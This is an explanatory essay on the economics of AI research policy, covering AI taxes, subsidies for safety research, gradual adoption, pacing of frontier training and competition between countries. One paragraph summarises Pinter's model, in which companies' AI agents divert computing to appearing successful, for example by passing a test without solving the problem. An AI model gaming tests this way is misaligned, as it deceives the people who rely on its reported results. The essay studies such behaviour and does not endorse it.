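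Acemoglu (2023), in *Distorted Innovation*, studies how markets divide scientists between two technologies. In his model, the ratio of technology 2 to technology 1 that is best for society, divided by the ratio the market produces, is

[(m₁/m₂) × (1 + m₂)/(1 + m₁) × (1 − h₂)/(1 − h₁)]^k.

Here m is each technology's markup, as a fraction of cost, and h is the share of its contribution to output that the harm it does cancels out. The exponent k is larger when one technology can easily replace the other, and when past discoveries in a field make new ones easier.

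Suppose the markups are equal, technology 1 is harmless, and harm cancels 20 per cent of what technology 2 contributes. The best ratio is then 64 per cent of the market's if k is 2, and 41 per cent if k is 4. Both values of k are invented, but the example shows how a moderate difference in harm can justify a large change in what scientists work on.

Differences in markups can also distort research. Acemoglu cites a study by Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams, who found that the American patent system favours treatments for late-stage cancer over prevention and early treatment. Patents last for a fixed time, and prevention trials take longer, which leaves fewer years to sell the product under patent.

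Acemoglu suspects that AI research concentrates too much on replacing workers. Suppose a company pays a worker $50,000, and a machine could do the job for $40,000. If the worker could produce only $35,000 elsewhere, the company saves $10,000 by automating the job, but society loses $5,000. Researchers may add to the problem by giving the most prestige to programs that match human performance. But his estimates cover industrial automation, health care and energy, so they do not measure the size of the distortion in AI.

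He does not want governments to choose individual projects, and he points out that they can correct for a measurable harm without doing so. Energy is the best-developed example. In *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012), Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues model scientists who choose between improving clean and dirty machines. Each discovery builds on earlier ones, so if dirty technology starts ahead, scientists keep improving it.

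The best policy in this model combines a carbon tax with a subsidy for clean research. The tax reduces pollution now, and the subsidy changes what scientists work on. A tax high enough to do both would cut production too much. If clean energy can replace dirty energy easily enough, the policy can end once clean technology is advanced enough that scientists will choose to work on it anyway. Waiting makes the switch more expensive because dirty technology gets further ahead.

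Companies respond to such incentives. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, by Philippe Aghion and four co-authors, analysed car patents from 80 countries and found that firms facing higher fuel prices, including tax, patented more clean technology and less dirty technology.

A similar policy for AI would charge for dangerous activities and subsidise research into safer systems. It could be temporary only if the safer systems could eventually do nearly everything the riskier ones can. Regulators would also find danger harder to measure than carbon emissions.

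Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, gives another reason to be careful with a uniform charge. In this model, companies' AI agents divert some of their computing power from useful work to appearing successful, for example by passing a test without solving the problem. The more they divert, the greater the risk of a loss that hits every company. Investors ignore their effect on this risk, so in an economy with one sector they can build too much AI capacity.

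With two sectors, the result can reverse. Suppose AI helps make both software and devices. More AI in the device sector makes software relatively scarce and raises its price, so the AI agents making software do more useful work. In Pinter's numerical example, a small charge on AI capacity in one sector makes people better off, while a charge in the other makes them worse off. A charge could therefore do harm, but the example doesn't show how likely that is in practice.

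### Supporting AI research broadly

People who favour broad support for AI research can point to the large gains that users get without paying for them, and to how quickly competitors learn from each other. Researchers also publish less when they move to companies. Grants and public computing could keep more of their research in universities, where others can use and check the results.

The main objection to a general subsidy is that it would mostly go to companies that already spend enormous sums, including those whose models pose the greatest risks. Open publication has a similar problem. Spillovers are valuable only if people do more good than harm with the knowledge, and a method for finding weaknesses in software helps attackers as well as defenders.

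Public computing for researchers avoids much of this objection. In January 2024 the US National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers and teachers access to computing, data and models, some contributed by companies. Academics generally publish what they find, and few of their projects approach the scale of a frontier training run. They can also test companies' safety claims, which companies have little reason to pay outsiders to do.

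The European Union has much larger plans. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said in November 2026 that Europe plans seven AI "gigafactories", or large computing centres, for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua. The spillover argument supports this only to the extent that the centres' users produce knowledge that others can build on. If a company uses one to train a private model that is slightly worse than its competitors', most of its work duplicates theirs. The company may still learn skills that help it use other companies' discoveries, as Cohen and Levinthal argued.

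Von der Leyen's broader aim is technological sovereignty, meaning less dependence on foreign suppliers. That may be a good reason to build the centres, but it does not show that Europe does too little AI research. If governments want spillovers, they could reserve some of the computing time for users who agree to publish their results.

### How much risk is growth worth?

The case for slowing AI down depends on how the possible harm compares with the gains. In 2024 Jones studied how much extinction risk people should accept in return for growth of 10 per cent a year. As Jones (2025) recalls in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, one surprising result was that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also helps people live longer.

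A simplified calculation (not Jones's own) shows why. Suppose that a person has 40 years left to live and values each at 4.5 times a year's consumption, or 180 years' consumption in total. AI would make the person ten times as rich but might kill everyone first. The highest acceptable risk is

1 − value of life without AI / value of life with AI.

| Assumption | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
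| Extra income loses value slowly (logarithmic utility) | 34% |
| Extra income loses value faster (the curve that Jones used in 2025) | 17% |
| The same, but AI makes people infinitely rich | 18% |
| The same, with ten times the income and twice as many years to live | 58% |
| The same, with no extra years, and income doubles even without AI | 7% |

With the second curve, great wealth adds little to the value of being alive, so even infinite income does not justify a risk of 20 per cent. Extra years of life are worth much more. The last row assumes that the economy would grow without AI, a change suggested in a commentary on Jones's 2024 article *The AI Dilemma*. People then have less to gain from taking the risk.

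The commentary also covers pausing AI to work on its safety. In the second row's example, the person loses 0.9 years' consumption from a one-year delay, while lowering the extinction risk by one percentage point is worth about 2.1 years' consumption to them. The delay is therefore worthwhile if it reduces the risk by more than about 0.4 percentage points. If AI could cure diseases, waiting would do more harm, because some people would die in the meantime. These figures exclude future generations, who would lose everything if humanity died out.

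### Adopting AI gradually

Some disasters would not end humanity, and society could sometimes learn about the danger before everyone depended on the technology. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some sectors could not then switch back. The longer nothing goes wrong, the less likely a disaster seems, so sectors should adopt the technology one after another, starting with those where it could do the least damage.

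In their example, a disaster has a 20 per cent chance of ever happening and, if it does, happens after 20 years on average. It would cost each sector using the new technology between one and five times its output every year, and half of these sectors could not switch back to the old one. The old technology improves by 2 per cent a year. The table gives the best share of sectors using the new technology, calculated from their formula.

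| Years from now | New technology improves by 2.6% a year | New technology improves by 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% |

The better technology should spread more slowly after the first couple of decades, because its damage grows with its abilities. Faster growth also puts more of the benefit in the distant future, so a short delay loses a smaller share of it. If the damage is small compared with what the technology produces, the better technology should spread faster.

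Companies adopt the technology too early in this model because they bear only part of the damage. A tax that differs between sectors can correct this. For a sector where a disaster would cost four times its output and the company would bear half of that, the best tax in the slower-growth case is 30 per cent of output after 20 years and 12 per cent after 40. A uniform tax cannot correct the order in which sectors adopt the technology if the most dangerous uses also cost companies the least. In that case, a government could bar the technology from the riskiest sectors for a time and allow it in the others.

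These results support caution in using AI more than they support slowing research. In the model, the technology improves at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it, and society learns about the danger simply by waiting. If people instead learn about the danger mainly by using AI, more early trials could be worthwhile.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning. They recommend a cap on how far a developer can scale up in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. A developer often knows more than the regulator and may care less about harm to others. In the paper's model, such a cap gives the best guaranteed result of all possible rules, whatever the developer knows or wants within the limits it assumes, and the regulator has no reason to abandon the rule later. The theory supports this form of regulation but does not determine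 how high the cap should be for AI.

Taxes work less well when developers disagree about the danger and the regulator cannot tell what each believes. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) proposes that the regulator first decide whether a system needs testing under controlled conditions, then use the results to allow or forbid its release.

A company can also slow down alone, though with limited effect. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment (how well the model does what people intend). In December the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated with a model that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days.

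This is not surprising, because Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research and its competitors have not stopped. By the earlier calculation, a three-day postponement does the public so little harm that lowering extinction risk by 0.004 percentage points would justify it. What Anthropic does with its six weeks will probably matter more than the extra days everyone else gets.

### What would an AI tax fall on?

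Several American politicians want to tax AI, but mostly for reasons other than slowing dangerous research. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax on large AI companies, paid in shares, to start a public investment fund. Senator Mark Kelly wants contributions from technology companies to support workers and infrastructure. Virginia's lawmakers have approved what seems to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use.

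Faivre and Cen compare the activities that a government could tax:

| What the government taxes | What the tax would discourage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity and water in data centres | Training and using AI | Companies can move the computing elsewhere |
| Purchases of computing | Training and using AI | Companies with their own data centres may escape it |
| Tokens or requests to a model | Using AI | It misses most of the training |
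| Unusually high profits | Little in particular | It does not depend on the harm |

Taxes on electricity, tokens or large training runs would not closely match the risk from a powerful new model. An electricity tax would fall equally on testing a model's safety and on making it more dangerous. A token tax would discourage ordinary use, which produces much of the benefit. Taxing training runs above a certain size would come closer, but companies could redesign their models to stay just below the threshold.

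For catastrophic risks, Faivre and Cen suggest a tax on excess profits may be appropriate. It would raise money from the companies that gain most but would hardly change the choice between a safe project and a risky one with the same profit. Some companies may also treat a tax as permission to keep taking risks. Taxes are therefore better suited to raising money and addressing local problems, such as strained electricity grids, than to preventing catastrophe.

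Tax revenue could pay for public oversight. Congress provided at least $55 million for AI research at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the 2026 budget year, including up to $10 million for CAISI, the centre that tests advanced models. A tax would fund such work more steadily than yearly budgets do, if the law reserved the money for it.

### Paying for safety research

A method that makes AI safer can help every developer and also protects people who buy nothing from them. Trout therefore expects companies to do too little safety research. The research has high upfront costs, competitors can use the results, and the race for customers encourages companies to spend their money on other things.

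Suppose that a new way of testing models costs $150 million to develop. It would save each of five developers $20 million and the public $400 million. No developer would pay for it alone. Even if all five shared the cost, they would lose $50 million between them, although society would gain $350 million. Developers could finance some safety research jointly, but here the government would have to contribute.

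Jones (2025) estimates how much to spend on reducing extinction risk from AI. American agencies value a life at around $10 million when they assess safety rules, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's output per person. In Jones's main example, the extinction risk is 1 per cent over ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's output would achieve half of that maximum reduction. Under these assumptions, Jones concludes that the best amount to spend is 15.8 per cent of output every year. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averages 8.1 per cent and is zero in a third of them.

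These percentages look too high, because the calculation seems to mix yearly and ten-year amounts. Spending 15.8 per cent of output for ten years costs about 1.6 years' output. It lowers the risk from 1 to 0.67 per cent, which on Jones's figures is worth only about 0.4 years' output. When the cost covers all ten years, the same equation gives optimal spending of zero for a 1 per cent risk, 8.3 per cent of output a year for a 5 per cent risk and 15.8 per cent for a 10 per cent risk. In a survey that Jones cites, AI researchers' median estimates of the risk were 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question.

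The case for a smaller programme does not depend on this model. If each life is valued at $10 million, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. A $10 billion programme would therefore be worth its cost if it lowered the risk of extinction by three in a million. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, similarly argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes, even without giving special weight to future generations.

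The weak point is that nobody has measured whether the money would reduce the risk even that much. A sudden increase in funding might also raise researchers' pay more than the amount of useful work. But $10 billion is about 180 times what Congress gave NIST for AI research, so a government could increase funding gradually and stop if the results were poor.

More spending on safety may also need to be paired with less spending on AI capacity. In Pinter's model, companies can pay to check their AI agents' work. If all of them check more and change nothing else, wages rise and useful work by AI becomes less profitable, which undoes part of the improvement. But a small shift of money from AI capacity to checking can make people better off.

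### When safety research also makes AI more capable

Some safety research makes AI more useful and so speeds up its development. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model is then trained to give the kind they prefer. Safety researchers helped develop this method to make AI follow human wishes, and it also helped make chatbots such as ChatGPT a commercial success.

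Suppose that each new generation of models carries a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe and developers will release four generations over some period. The total risk is about 3.9 per cent. A new safety method cuts the risk per generation to 0.8 per cent, but it also makes the models better at research, so developers release six generations in the same time. The total risk rises to about 4.7 per cent. The method may still be worth having, because people also get the benefits of two more generations, but a subsidy meant only to reduce the risk over that period would have failed.

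This makes a tax credit for safety research hard to design. Relabelling would be even harder to detect than with basic research, since making a model follow instructions is both safety work and product development. Companies already have a commercial reason to fund such work. Public money probably does more good where customers would pay little, such as independent testing, reporting of accidents and protection against the theft of models. Even this work is not fully separate from product development, because a good test of dangerous abilities also shows developers how to improve those abilities.

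### When countries compete

Competition between governments can lead countries to subsidise research that should be taxed. Suppose that a dollar of AI research brings others 34.3 cents a year in benefits and 40 cents in expected harm, so the world as a whole should tax it. A country that receives half of the benefits and suffers a fifth of the harm gains about 17 cents and loses 8, so it will want to subsidise the research. It may also hope to take business from foreign companies, which would benefit that country but not the world. Europe's gigafactories could benefit Europe and still add to a subsidy race of this kind.

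A country that taxes or limits AI alone may lose research to countries that don't. Faivre and Cen warn that companies could move their data centres, training runs or reported profits. If the research moves somewhere with weaker rules, the danger could increase. Countries could reduce this problem by adopting similar taxes together, but each would then be tempted to attract business by lowering its own.

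A country acting alone can sometimes make a difference. In a two-country version of the clean-technology model, Acemoglu and colleagues found that regulation in the richer region may be enough to prevent a global disaster if clean and dirty technology are close substitutes. The equivalent for AI would be a leading country making safer systems good enough that others prefer them. This is least likely to work where the danger comes from the same abilities that make a system valuable, as in military uses.

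Competition between countries is least of a problem for safety research. A country that pays for better tests does not raise its own companies' costs, and it benefits if foreign developers use the tests too. Each country still has a reason to let others pay, but the case for the $10 billion programme rests on American lives alone, so the United States would not need to wait for an agreement. Safety research that also makes AI more capable is harder to share, because a government that fears falling behind may keep the results secret, leaving foreign developers without the safer methods.
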